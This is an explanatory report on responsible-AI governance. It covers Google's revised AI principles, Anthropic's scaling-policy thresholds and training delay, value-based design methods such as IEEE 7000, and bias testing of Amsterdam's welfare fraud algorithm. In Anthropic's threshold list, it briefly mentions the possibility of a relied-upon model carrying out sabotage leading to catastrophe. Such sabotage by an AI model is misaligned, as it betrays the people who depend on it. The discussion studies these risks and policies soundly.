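| Benefits and risks | Proceed where likely benefits substantially exceed foreseeable risks and downsides | Proceed where likely benefits substantially outweigh foreseeable risks |
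| Bias | Avoid unjust effects on people, with a list of characteristics such as race, income and political belief | Use testing and safeguards to avoid unfair bias |
| Accountability | Opportunities for feedback, explanation and appeal; human direction and control | Human oversight, due diligence and feedback |
| Privacy | Notice, consent, transparency and control over data | Promote privacy and security |
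| Intellectual property | Not mentioned | Respect it |
| Weapons | Won't build technology whose principal purpose is to injure people or directly facilitate injury | Not mentioned |
| Surveillance | Won't build technology for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms | Not mentioned |
| International law and human rights | Won't build technology whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles | Use oversight and due diligence to align with widely accepted principles |

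Google already had a rule in 2018 to weigh benefits against risks, in almost the same words as in 2025, but it also had bans on weapons and surveillance. In Umbrello and van de Poel's terms, Google kept the value it wanted to promote and removed two constraints.

Google also removed explanation and appeal from its stated principles, though it may still offer both in some products. As in the choice between the two housing benefit systems, someone weighing benefits and risks can easily overlook the loss of a right to challenge a decision.

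Google's 2018 bans left room for judgment. The fourth, on technologies likely to cause overall harm, required weighing benefits against risks. Google also said it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. Software that guides a missile was clearly banned, but the launcher software is harder to classify, because the Army could use it to plan a strike or to warn a village. Still, under the 2018 text, an employee who objected to a project could argue that it broke a specific clause. Under the 2025 text, the employee has to show that managers misjudged the benefits and risks, probably without access to the contract.

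### Google's reasons and its critics

Google gave several reasons in the blog post that announced the change. AI had become a general-purpose technology that billions of people use, and governments and standards bodies had published common principles that companies could now follow. There was also a global competition for leadership in AI. Google said democracies should lead in AI, guided by "freedom, equality, and respect for human rights", and that companies and governments with those values should work together, including on national security.

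Only the last reason directly concerns weapons, and it is a values-led argument. If democracies need good weapons to survive, a company that values democracy may have a duty to help build them. Andrew Ng, who prefers the term "responsible AI" to "AI safety", welcomed the change and said he couldn't understand why an American company would refuse to help its country's soldiers.

The point about general-purpose technology is weaker. The 2018 principles already allowed for the difficulty of controlling what every customer does with a widely available model. In them, Google promised to consider whether it was supplying a general tool or building something for a particular customer. Google could have kept a ban on custom-built weapons.

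Parul Koul, a Google engineer and president of the Alphabet Workers Union, told *Wired* that the company had dropped its commitment without asking employees or the public, although staff had long opposed building weapons. Margaret Mitchell, who once co-led Google's ethical AI team, told Bloomberg that the change erased the work of many people there, and that Google would now probably work directly on technology that can kill. Koul's objection is about who decides, so it would stand even if every weapon Google built were justified. The text of the principles can't confirm Mitchell's prediction, because it allows Google to build weapons without showing that the company plans to.

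According to ConductAtlas' *Google AI Principles*, a page that tracks changes to company policies, the 2025 wording was still in force on 24 September 2026.

### What Google reports in 2026

Google defines responsibility more broadly than Microsoft does. On its public policy site, Google says that people have come to associate AI responsibility with avoiding risks, but that it also includes improving lives and tackling scientific and social problems. Google's *Progress Report* (February 2026) covers both avoiding risks and providing these benefits.

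Google says it manages risk through expert reviews before launch and a forum at Google DeepMind that approves model releases. It also reports that a specialist team ran more than 350 exercises in 2025 to try to make its products generate harmful content. Google tested its Gemini 3 model for severe dangers, such as help with cyberattacks, and gave outside evaluators early access.

Google says its forecasts of significant floods cover more than two billion people in 150 countries. In Nigeria, a charity used the forecasts to send money to households before the water arrived, and over 3,250 households could evacuate and protect their belongings. Google's software for detecting diabetic eye disease has supported nearly a million screenings.

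These benefits are real, and a report that covered only harm would leave them out. But they can't justify an unrelated product. If Google sold software that helped a government track protesters, helping families escape a flood in Nigeria would not make up for the harm to the protesters. In its blog post, Google promises to weigh the benefits and risks of "specific work", which is the right comparison. The progress report gives no example of a project whose risks were found to outweigh its benefits.

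### Anthropic: capability thresholds

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy covers only catastrophic risks, which the company describes as the most severe potential harms from advanced AI, such as threats to human existence or to the stability of global systems. "Scaling" means building more capable models, mainly by using more computing power and data. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) summarises the first version, from September 2023, as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk below acceptable levels.

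Microsoft's sensitive use reviews start from what people might do with a product. Anthropic's policy starts from what a model is able to do. Under version 2, it worked roughly like this:

1. Anthropic defined a dangerous capability in advance, such as giving people with a basic scientific education significant help in making biological weapons.
2. It tested its models for the capability at regular intervals.
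3. If a model had the capability, or Anthropic couldn't rule it out, the model needed stronger safeguards, known as AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3).
4. Some of these safeguards made misuse harder, for example by using other AI models to screen requests and answers. Others protected the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft.
5. Without adequate safeguards, Anthropic was not supposed to deploy the model or continue training it.

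Anthropic first applied ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the biological threshold. So the policy changed how the company released a product. But eight days earlier, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, a revision the company called minor. The revision may have been sensible, but a company that can change a standard shortly before having to meet it isn't bound by it as a manufacturer is bound by law.

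A threshold gives a clear instruction only if testers can tell whether a model's capabilities have crossed it, which is also getting harder. In February 2026, Anthropic said on its page of updates to the policy that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and depended on judgements "more subjective than we would like".

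### The 2026 rewrite

Version 3.0, which Anthropic (2026) announced on 24 February, changed what happens at a threshold. The company now separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, lists four thresholds:

- help with known types of chemical or biological weapons
- the ability to replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones
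- models that people rely on heavily, with access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage leading to a later catastrophe
- the automation or dramatic acceleration of research in key fields, which Anthropic currently tests for AI research

Anthropic would consider the last threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research plausibly doubled the pace of progress. For example, if developers use three times as much computing power in a normal year and their methods become three times as efficient, the combined effect is like a ninefold increase in computing power. At double the pace, one year would bring two normal years of progress, equivalent to an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

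At that point, Anthropic thinks every leading developer should make a strong argument that not even a powerful state or the developer's own chief executive could use its models to cause a catastrophe. But Anthropic doesn't promise to meet this standard if other developers don't. On its own, it plans to keep and analyse records of all critical development work, pursue ambitious security projects, test its models' behaviour and publish risk reports with outside review. It has also made some commitments that apply only if it is confident competitors are doing the same.

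The reason for the change is a collective action problem. If one careful company stops while others continue, the least careful will set the pace, and the careful one will no longer be able to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic says this hasn't happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

Under its earlier policy, Anthropic compared a model's risk with an acceptable level, regardless of what other companies did. Following this argument, it now also considers what competitors would do if it stopped. Its risk reports are supposed to explain whether the benefits of its models to the world justify the risks. Anthropic has therefore moved in the same direction as Google, from setting a limit on risk towards weighing risks against benefits, although its policy covers the risks in much more detail.

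*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, argues that being honest about constraints is better on balance than keeping commitments a company wouldn't follow in practice. It also raises the concern that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks after Anthropic's first version.

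The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider such commitments worthless. The employee who led the policy's rewrite defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* but accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression that it was "binding ourselves to the mast". That impression mattered because customers, staff and legislators could reasonably have relied on it. If a company uses the collective action argument freely, it could justify dropping almost any burdensome safeguard, since competitors that go without the safeguard gain an advantage.

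Later versions restored some outside control. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's board, has been able to request external reviews of risk reports, and the reviewers need its approval.

### The training delay of November 2026

Version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy states that the company remains free to pause development even when the policy doesn't require it. Anthropic used that freedom in November 2026. Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei had called for slower AI development in a September essay.

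According to the paragraph reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic wanted time to improve the security of its model weights and the model's alignment. No incident had prompted the decision to pause. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The delay is evidence against the most cynical view of the rewrite, that Anthropic would never again slow down when doing so put it at a disadvantage. Anthropic delayed without a promise that competitors would do the same, which the collective action argument suggests a company can't be expected to do. But Amodei presents the delay as a choice rather than something a threshold required. Anthropic chose the standard, the date and the length of the delay, and it could choose differently next time.

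### What a policy on catastrophe leaves out

Suppose the CV software runs on Claude and selects women at two-thirds of the rate for men. The scaling policy doesn't cover this bias, because the software crosses none of the four thresholds. Anthropic acknowledges that catastrophic risks aren't the only important ones and leaves the others to its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society. The two restrictions that led to its dispute with the Pentagon also came from its terms of use.

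This division is defensible, because a short policy on a few severe dangers is easier to follow and check than one that covers everything. Critics of the word "safety" complain that it covers too much. Microsoft and Google also have separate frameworks for severe dangers from their most capable models, but Anthropic's has the word "responsible" in its name. A buyer who knows that Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard covers unequal selection rates might assume that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy does too.

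### Teams that companies dissolved

Companies need people to apply their written rules, but several have broken up the teams that did. Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team in September 2022. Two months later, after Elon Musk bought Twitter, Twitter laid off almost all of the team that studied the ethics of its algorithms. In November 2023, Meta split up its Responsible AI team and moved most of its members to generative AI. *Wired* reported in January 2024 that Google had split up the team that checked projects against its AI principles. In May 2024, OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, resigned and said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

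The newsletter Platformer reported in March 2023 that Microsoft had laid off its ethics and society team, which had helped designers apply the company's principles to products. The team had about 30 people in 2020 and seven after a reorganisation in October 2022. The requirements in Microsoft's Standard stayed the same, and the company kept the Office of Responsible AI, which writes the rules. Microsoft said it was increasing its overall investment in the field.

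Dissolving a team doesn't always reduce a company's work on responsibility. Specialists who move into a product team may learn about problems sooner and have a better chance of fixing them. But they usually answer to a manager who has a launch date to meet. Microsoft now has both a central office and "champions" in its product groups.

### Ethics work and launch dates

Interviews with practitioners suggest that launch dates often take priority over ethical concerns. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Sanna Ali and colleagues at Stanford and Google interviewed technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into product development. They found three main obstacles. Companies organise work around product launches, so ethical concerns that threaten a launch date are unwelcome. Companies also reward what they can measure, and ethics is hard to measure. Finally, they reorganise so often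 that practitioners lose the colleagues who had learned to listen to them. People who raised concerns took a personal risk, especially if they came from marginalised groups.

Microsoft's method handles the second obstacle fairly well, because a target of five percentage points gives a team something to measure. It may do less for concerns that don't fit a requirement. A fairness benchmark would not help an engineer who thinks the company shouldn't build the product. David Widder and colleagues collected ethical concerns from 115 survey respondents and 21 interviewees who worked in software for *It's about power* (2023). Some worried about bugs, but others objected to military work or surveillance, or questioned whether their industry should exist. Even relatively powerful engineers often couldn't resolve their concerns, partly because they feared for their jobs.

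Both studies rely on what volunteers reported, and people with bad experiences may have been more willing to talk. They also predate the review systems that Microsoft and Google describe in 2026. However, the companies seem to accept that speaking up can be risky. Microsoft has updated its whistleblower policy to cover concerns about AI. Anthropic has a policy against retaliation and in 2026 gave employees a way to ask informally about possible violations of its scaling policy. An employee who thinks a hiring product treats women unfairly would have to use a different channel.

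## Design methods that start from values, and tests of them

Microsoft's teams turn six principles into requirements, but the company chose the same six for all its products. Value-sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and other researchers began developing in the 1990s, instead starts from the people each product affects. Later methods, including an international standard, add a fixed sequence of steps. Researchers have tested these methods mostly with students and small groups of designers, so there is more evidence about the ideas participants have than about the products they release.

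### Value-sensitive design

Designers who use value-sensitive design move back and forth between three kinds of investigation. In the conceptual part, they work out which values are at stake and whom the product affects, including "indirect stakeholders", who never use it but feel its effects. In the empirical part, they interview, survey or observe the people affected. In the technical part, they examine how the product's features support or hinder the values.

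For the CV software, recruiters are direct stakeholders and applicants are mostly indirect ones. The designers might assume that applicants care mainly about equal selection rates, then learn in interviews that many also want to know whether a person read their CV. When they examine the software, they might find that it keeps no record of which CVs a recruiter opened. The company could add that record and tell applicants what it shows.

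Value-sensitive design has more than 200 published case studies, but researchers who work on a competing method have criticized it. Bednar and Spiekermann (2023), in *The Power of Ethics*, repeat the objection that values without an ethical theory behind them are only preferences. For example, if recruiters say they value speed above everything, the designers need some reason to give weight to the applicants' wish for a human reader. Spiekermann and Winkler (2022), in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*, add that companies can't follow the method consistently because it lacks a strict process.

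### IEEE 7000, from a value to a button

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that writes technical standards, published IEEE 7000 in 2021. The standard sets out a process for addressing ethical concerns when designing a system, with or without AI. The process comes from value-based engineering, a method that Sarah Spiekermann of the Vienna University of Economics and Business first sketched in 2016. She was vice-chair of the group that wrote the standard. Spiekermann and Winkler (2020) say the method differs from technology impact assessment because the method doesn't focus only on harm to values.

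One published case is an app that tracks people's locations inside a fashion shop with older customers. The first design step is to describe the setting in which people will use the app. One group of students read a list of common AI values, including privacy, and concluded that privacy was the app's most important ethical challenge. A second group skipped the list and talked to customers at the shop. They concluded that helpfulness was the most important value the app could offer, and that customers would share their location in return for it.

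Spiekermann and Winkler take this as a warning that lists of values can narrow people's thinking. They may be right, but the groups differed both in what they had read and in whether they had met customers, so the comparison can't separate the two effects.

The team next looks for values by asking a question from each of three ethical theories:

- Utilitarianism, which judges actions by their consequences: what would get better or worse, and for whom, if people used the app on a large scale?
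- Virtue ethics, which is about good character: how would the app change people in the long run? Customers might become less patient with staff, for example.
- Duty ethics, which is about principles everyone should follow: does the app affect any principle that the team wants to preserve in society? One might be that nobody should have to accept tracking to get served.

The team then sorts the answers into "core values" and "value qualities". A core value, such as helpfulness, is worth having for its own sake. Value qualities are the particular ways it shows up, such as quick access to sales staff or easier orientation in the shop. Because customers won't think of everything, the team adds missing qualities to each group from the law and the philosophical literature. For example, a customer who worries about the shop selling location data may not mention the right to have the data deleted,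 which European data protection law provides.

Executives and stakeholder representatives now rank the core values. Among other things, they must consider whether stakeholders agree that the system is good for society, whether the organisation is using people merely as a means, and whether its leaders can personally accept responsibility for the ranking. They also consider laws and existing guidelines, so privacy may move above helpfulness, or at least high enough for the app to be lawful. If the company still wants to go ahead, the team writes a requirement for each value quality, ideally with a testable threshold.

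Some requirements need a management decision. Suppose the team requires staff to reach 95% of callers within two minutes, and customers press the help button 60 times an hour. If each call takes five minutes, answering them all takes five people working without breaks. With three people, 24 callers an hour would go unserved, however good the software is. Spiekermann and Winkler also say, without these numbers, that the retailer has to hire enough staff.

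The team lists the threats that could prevent the app from meeting the technical requirements and designs a "control" against each one. If the stakes are high, it also estimates how likely each threat is and how much damage it would do, and records the risk that remains. The table shows the process for two values, with illustrative thresholds, threats and controls.

| | Helpfulness | Privacy |
|---|---|---|
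| Value quality | Quick access to sales staff | Informed consent |
| Requirement | Staff reach 95% of callers within two minutes | Customers can consent easily, using information that a layperson understands |
| Management decision | Hire enough staff | Be open about how the shop uses the data |
| Threat | The app shows staff the wrong floor | Tracking starts before the customer has agreed |
| Control | Customers can correct their position | Tracking stays off until the customer agrees |

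The team records the whole chain in a "value register" so an outsider can trace the green help button back to the customers who wanted help. After release, the team checks whether the values were realised in practice and repeats the analysis if they weren't.

The last steps look like ordinary risk management, but more things count as a loss. An analyst who starts from harm would ask how the app might expose or mislead customers. Under IEEE 7000, it also counts as a loss if nobody comes when a customer presses the button, even though the customer is no worse off than in a shop without the app.

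The ranking is less helpful when two values conflict. Spiekermann and Winkler say the method doesn't treat core values as trade-offs, but the app can't send help without knowing where the customer is. A good design can reduce the conflict, for example by recording customers' locations only when they press the button. If the retailer also wants to study how customers move around the shop, somebody has to decide how much privacy to give up.

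### Product roadmaps and ethical theories compared

Bednar and Spiekermann tested the three ethical questions on 71 students in a master's programme in information systems. Twelve assessed an app for bicycle couriers who deliver restaurant food, and 24 assessed a fictitious smart teddy bear for young children. The other 35 worked in 18 teams on a real start-up's telemedicine platform, which refers patients to recommended specialists.

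Every student did two tasks in the same order. After about six hours of lectures on innovation planning, they wrote a product roadmap (a plan of the features a company will add over time) based on new technology, competitors and users' presumed needs. After another six hours of lectures, on the ethical theories, they listed the product's benefits and harms, its effects on character and the principles it affected, and derived features from them. The researchers counted an idea only the first time a student or team mentioned it, but the percentages below include repeats.

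| | Product roadmap | Ethical theories |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas related to a value, average per student or team | 5.4 | 17.8 |
| Harmful effects, average | 0 | 10.0 |
| Groups of affected people, average | 2.3 | 4.9 |
| Technical values, such as ease of use | 62% | 5% |
| Economic values, such as efficiency | 15% | 14% |
| Individual values, such as free time | 19% | 51% |
| Social values, such as human contact | 2% | 11% |
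| Environmental values | 0% | 1% |

Using the theories, the students thought of exhausted couriers and of children whose creativity suffers because they constantly play with a digital toy. Their ideas also overlapped less than those from the roadmaps. The average value idea from a roadmap was shared by 70% of the participants working on the same product, compared with 40% for the ethical task.

The students came up with the most value ideas when using utilitarianism, 9.3 on average, compared with 5.9 for virtue ethics and 2.5 for duty ethics. But they always applied utilitarianism first and duty ethics last, when they had already used up many of the obvious ideas, so the averages don't show that utilitarianism is the most productive theory.

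None of the students mentioned a harm in a roadmap, but the researchers asked for harms only in the ethical task, so the students may just have answered the questions in front of them. A fairer test would include a third group whose only instruction was to look for harm. That group might also have thought of the exhausted couriers, though probably not of the value of human contact. Without such a group, the study shows that values-led questions add a lot to ordinary product planning, but it doesn't show that they work better than harm-led ones.

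The fixed order is another problem, because by the second task the students knew the product better and had attended twice as many lectures. Removing repeated ideas, however, counts against the later task. Bednar and Spiekermann acknowledge that they can't treat the comparison as a proper experiment, and that professionals with industry knowledge might plan differently. The students also earned credit for the work and later took an exam on both methods. The study counted ideas without judging how useful they were, and one of its two authors had developed the method.

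### Finding harms and investing anyway

Bednar (2023) reports in *Bridging ethics and technology design* that, after the roadmap, about 90% of the students assessing the courier app and the teddy bear also said they would invest in the product. That share fell to about 50% to 60% after the three ethical analyses.

The telemedicine platform hardly lost any support. After the roadmap, 13 of the 18 teams would have invested, and at the end 15 would, although by then they were judging a version with their own improvements. Every team had found potential harms, and 16 had found some with each of the three theories. Bednar sees the teams' continued support as a bias in favour of new technology, but it may also be because the start-up's chief executive had presented the platform to the students in person.

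For all three products, people who rejected an investment had on average found more harms relative to benefits than people who accepted it. But a count is a poor guide to whether a product is worth building, because it gives small benefits and serious harms equal weight. A teddy bear with ten small benefits and one serious harm, such as a camera that strangers can watch through, would score plus nine.

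The order of the tasks may also have affected these decisions, since students who have just spent hours on ethics may want to appear critical. A follow-up study of the courier app partly addresses this by having separate groups each use only one theory. Duty ethics again led to the most rejections.

### Designers who noticed harm first

In *How Designers Envision Value-Oriented AI Design Concepts with Generative AI* (Sinlapanuntakul, Dangol and colleagues, 2026), 16 of 18 professional designers struggled to turn a value into concrete design ideas. Each designer chose one value from a list of ten, then had 20 minutes to sketch a future AI product for designers, with help from chatbots or image generators. They gave interviews afterwards.

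The researchers conclude that designers recognise harm more readily than they describe what fulfilling a value would look like. One designer felt that a chatbot's suggestions for giving users control created "the appearance of choice without real agency", but couldn't say exactly why. Others rejected suggestions that felt harmful and worked out what they valued in the process. The conclusion is an interpretation of interviews and observations, so it doesn't measure how large the difference is.

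Most of the designers chose efficiency as their value, and AI tools readily produce ideas for it. Thirteen of the 18 accepted some suggestions too easily because the suggestions sounded technically expert and seemed to fit the chosen value. A project that starts from values may therefore start from the value the designer's software handles best.

### Twenty-four cards

*Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit to Support Reflective Juxtaposition* (Sinlapanuntakul, Moon and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of cards designed by the same research group. Fourteen cards are for values that a design should enable and ten are for values it should safeguard, a division inspired by Umbrello and van de Poel's distinction between promoted and respected values. Each card has a definition, examples and questions. Designers can place two cards side by side to see where the values conflict. The toolkit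 also includes a small library that explains what AI can do.

In the first test, 30 designers watched videos about the cards and the library. They rated the whole set 6.5 out of 7 for usefulness but only 5.6 for how likely they were to adopt it. Most didn't want to leave their usual design software to use it. Many also disliked the sliders for scoring a concept on each value, and one asked how a 5 on trust differed from a 6. The researchers removed the sliders and moved the cards into FigJam, an online whiteboard that many designers already use.

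Twelve other designers then used the new version for about 45 minutes. One was sketching an AI system that tells stressed students to take a break. After placing the autonomy card next to the creativity support card, the designer realised that the system took a decision away from the students, and restructured the idea. Another had given every resident a personalised neighbourhood feed, and added a shared feed so that neighbours would still see some of the same things. Eleven of the 12 came up with specific features for their values only after using the cards.

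The researchers also report that designers who saw a harm card in the first ten minutes made more changes to their basic idea, an average of 3.26 compared with 1.84 for the others. They take this as evidence for considering harm early. But these designers also had more time left to make changes. If everyone revised at the same pace after seeing a harm card, a designer with 35 minutes left would make 1.75 times as many changes as one with 20 minutes left, which is close to the reported ratio of 1.77.

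The averages of 3.26 and 1.84 are puzzling because no group of 12 or fewer designers could produce them if each designer made a whole number of changes. The researchers may have counted in some other way, or there may be a mistake. They also had no group without cards, and they didn't randomly assign designers to see the harm cards early or late.

### Harm as a route to values

The designers' experiences suggest that a team that can't say what it values can start by asking what feels wrong about a design. The team can then work out which interest the design damages and ask what would serve that interest well.

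The last step is easy to skip. Suppose a recruiter is uneasy because the company's CV-screening software rejects people within seconds, in the middle of the night. The company could delay the emails until the next afternoon, which would remove the discomfort without helping applicants. If the team asks why instant rejection seems wrong, it may conclude that applicants want someone to consider them properly. It could then have a recruiter check doubtful rejections and give applicants feedback they can use elsewhere.

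Design methods that start from values are more likely to catch harms that a participant can feel. One designer who chose sustainability sketched an AI system to measure how sustainable other products are, but ignored the computing the system itself would need. The students in Vienna also barely considered the environment, despite working through three ethical theories. A checklist that included energy use would probably have caught both omissions, so lists of known harms are still useful to teams that start from values.

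Neither of the designer studies can show that the designs would lead to better products for anyone. The designers judged their own thinking, the researchers who made the cards also ran the study, and nobody built the products or showed the designs to the people they were meant for. The sessions also set aside time for reflection, which designers with a launch date may not have. A stronger test would randomly give some teams value cards, some harm cards and some neither, then ask affected people to rate the results without knowing which cards each team had, if any.

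### Choosing between several ideas

Most of these methods start with a product that somebody already wants to build. In *Making the Right Thing*, Jung, Saxena and colleagues (2025) look at an earlier decision, how a company chooses among several ideas for using AI. They designed a process to let a team compare 10 to 20 ideas in no more than two hours. For each idea, the team considers the benefits, the technical, financial and ethical risks, and the risk that users won't want the product.

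Professionals who tried the process were open to discussing ethical concerns at this stage, and they picked out ideas with low risks and high benefits. But they said they don't often brainstorm new products, so many companies may have no obvious occasion for such a meeting.

Comparing ideas makes it easier to turn one down. Suppose a company wants to fill jobs faster and considers three ideas: software that ranks CVs, software that schedules interviews and software that helps managers write clearer job advertisements. An employee who objects to ranking applicants only has to show that another idea is better, whereas if ranking were the only idea, they would have to show that it was unacceptable. The company still needs firm limits, though, or a large enough saving could outweigh the ethical risk.

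### Did the methods change working products?

The evidence from real projects is more limited, and Spiekermann and Winkler's comes from their own group's case studies. One was with Yoma, a UNICEF platform that offers young people training and work opportunities. Its chief technology officer said that value-based engineering would bring an "80–85% change" in how one designs a system, and that he would use it again. This is encouraging, but it is one manager's estimate of a change in the design process, and it doesn't show which features changed or whether young people were better off.

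In the other case, a telemedicine company had already settled its business purpose when the value analysis began, and its managers were reluctant to change it. This fits the Collingridge dilemma and is a reason to use such methods early. It also suggests that a value analysis has little effect when managers are free to ignore it.

Better evidence would be a documented change in what a product does. Microsoft's withdrawal of emotion estimates is one such change, though it didn't come from IEEE 7000. A value register could provide similar evidence if companies published it along with the ideas they dropped.

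Costs may explain some of the reluctance. Spiekermann and Winkler say that a company that applies the method to an existing system must be prepared to invest heavily, often in a different technical architecture. It may also have to give up suppliers that won't let it examine their systems. Investors have to accept all this for the sake of people who may not be customers.

### Whose values do designers find?

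The oldest objection to promoting values is that somebody powerful has to choose them, and it applies to these methods too. The company selects the stakeholders, its team writes down what they say, and its executives help rank the results. In the tests, students spoke for couriers, children and patients. The cards' designers drew up the 24 values and acknowledge that they developed and tested them mainly in Western technology companies.

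Defenders of IEEE 7000 can reply that it was written with this problem in mind. Under the standard, a broad group of stakeholders, including critical ones, answers the three ethical questions alongside the project team. In places with a different philosophical or spiritual tradition, the standard encourages a fourth question based on that tradition. The law and human rights agreements also influence the ranking, so executives can't simply put their own preferences first. A company that doesn't ask anyone still builds values into its product without knowing which ones.

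This is a good argument for using such a method instead of none, but the method doesn't give stakeholders any power. The older customers in the fashion shop could tell the students that they would share their location in exchange for help, but they couldn't stop the retailer from later using the same data to decide which customers were worth helping. They would need a veto, a contract or a law to do that. The difference between being heard and being able to refuse matters even more when a government consults people, as Amsterdam did about its welfare fraud algorithm.

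## Amsterdam's welfare fraud algorithm

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to pick out welfare applications for its investigators to look at more closely. Over the next four years the city assessed the algorithm's effect on people's rights, tested it for bias and consulted a council of benefit recipients and their advocates, which told the city to stop. Amsterdam ran a pilot on real applicants anyway, found that it couldn't rule out discrimination, and cancelled the project in November 2023.

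The officials wanted to measure and reduce harm, while their critics objected to the purpose of the system. The city also let journalists examine the algorithm, which is rare. According to *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, the AI that governments use in welfare and employment has had comparatively few independent evaluations.

### Why the city wanted an algorithm

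Dutch officials had good reason to be careful. The national government had used an algorithm to create risk profiles for fraud in childcare benefits, and over six years the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021. In February 2020 a court in The Hague had ruled against SyRI, another system for detecting welfare fraud. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025) explains that the court decided the law behind SyRI didn't strike a fair balance between detecting fraud and the right to privacy. Amsterdam itself had used a "Fraud Scorecard" that treated education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors.

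The city's ordinary process had problems too. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, explains that a caseworker reads each application and sends suspicious ones to investigators. They can request bank records, summon applicants to city hall and sometimes visit their homes unannounced. Payments may be late in the meantime. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, and Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser who used to investigate fraud, says that in those cases the city may have "wrongly harassed people".

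Smart Check was supposed to replace the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted it to flag fewer applicants and to do so more accurately. According to an internal projection, it would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

### What the model learned from

Smart Check used an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that adds up a separate contribution from each input, so staff can see what raised an applicant's score. Its 15 inputs included the applicant's assets, earlier benefit claims and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies for such characteristics, like postcodes. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the model flagged applications with risk scores above 0.56.

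*Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, describes three steps that followed when the model flagged an application. One employee checked whether the application really needed investigating, a second investigated it, and a third decided on the benefit. Staff also received training and instructions meant to stop them from trusting the model too much.

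The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, each labelled for whether the case had been "investigation-worthy". This label was the weakest part of the design because, as the city admitted, labelling was open to subjective interpretation. If caseworkers had wrongly labelled non-Dutch applicants more often than Dutch ones, the model would learn to do the same, even without data on anyone's nationality.

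The past investigations also differed from the applications that Smart Check would screen. More than half of the training cases were labeled "investigation-worthy", but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. A model trained on such data will tend to flag too many people unless its designers correct for the difference.

### The Participation Council says stop

The city did most of what guidelines on responsible AI recommend. It completed a data protection assessment, an AI impact assessment and a human rights assessment. The human rights assessment was similar in purpose to the one that EU law will require of public bodies from December 2027. The city also consulted its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all three approved the project.

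The Participation Council did not. This body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives advised the city on welfare, and officials first presented Smart Check to it in the autumn of 2021. In March 2022, after two more meetings, it advised the city to discontinue the experiment. Openresearch.amsterdam, a research site hosted by the city, lists three objections:

- Some inputs, such as year of birth, were discriminatory.
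- The city would process too much personal data to find a small number of irregularities.
- The city was using algorithms on residents' data without transparency or democratic control.

The second objection is based partly on how few applications are fraudulent. The council put the share at about 3%, so for every 1,000 applicants, the model would score 970 honest people to help find 30 dishonest ones. Officials could reply that caseworkers already read all 1,000 applications, and that Smart Check screened for honest mistakes as well as fraud.

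The city responded to the first objection by removing age from the model and cutting the number of inputs. It couldn't resolve the other two by changing the model, and the council had no power to force the city to stop. Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have agreed, saying there was "too much emotion in that group" about the benefits system. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime council member, said "everyone was against it".

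### The first bias test

In May 2022 the city tested the model on about a year of recent applications. Experts reinvestigated the cases it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. It was also about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

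The city compared these results with its caseworkers' record, which governments rarely do. The caseworkers were also biased, but against different groups. They were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

Whether a gap counts as bias depends on what one measures. Lighthouse Reports calculated four common measures for the first version of the model:

| Measure | Question | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
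|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | What share of the group does the model flag? | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | What share of the whole group does it wrongly flag? | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | Among people not worth investigating, what share does it flag? | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate | Among people it flags, what share does it flag wrongly? | 39.6% | 33.3% |

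The model appears to have been unfair to non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures. It was unfair to Dutch applicants by the fourth, because a flag against a Dutch person was more likely to be a mistake.

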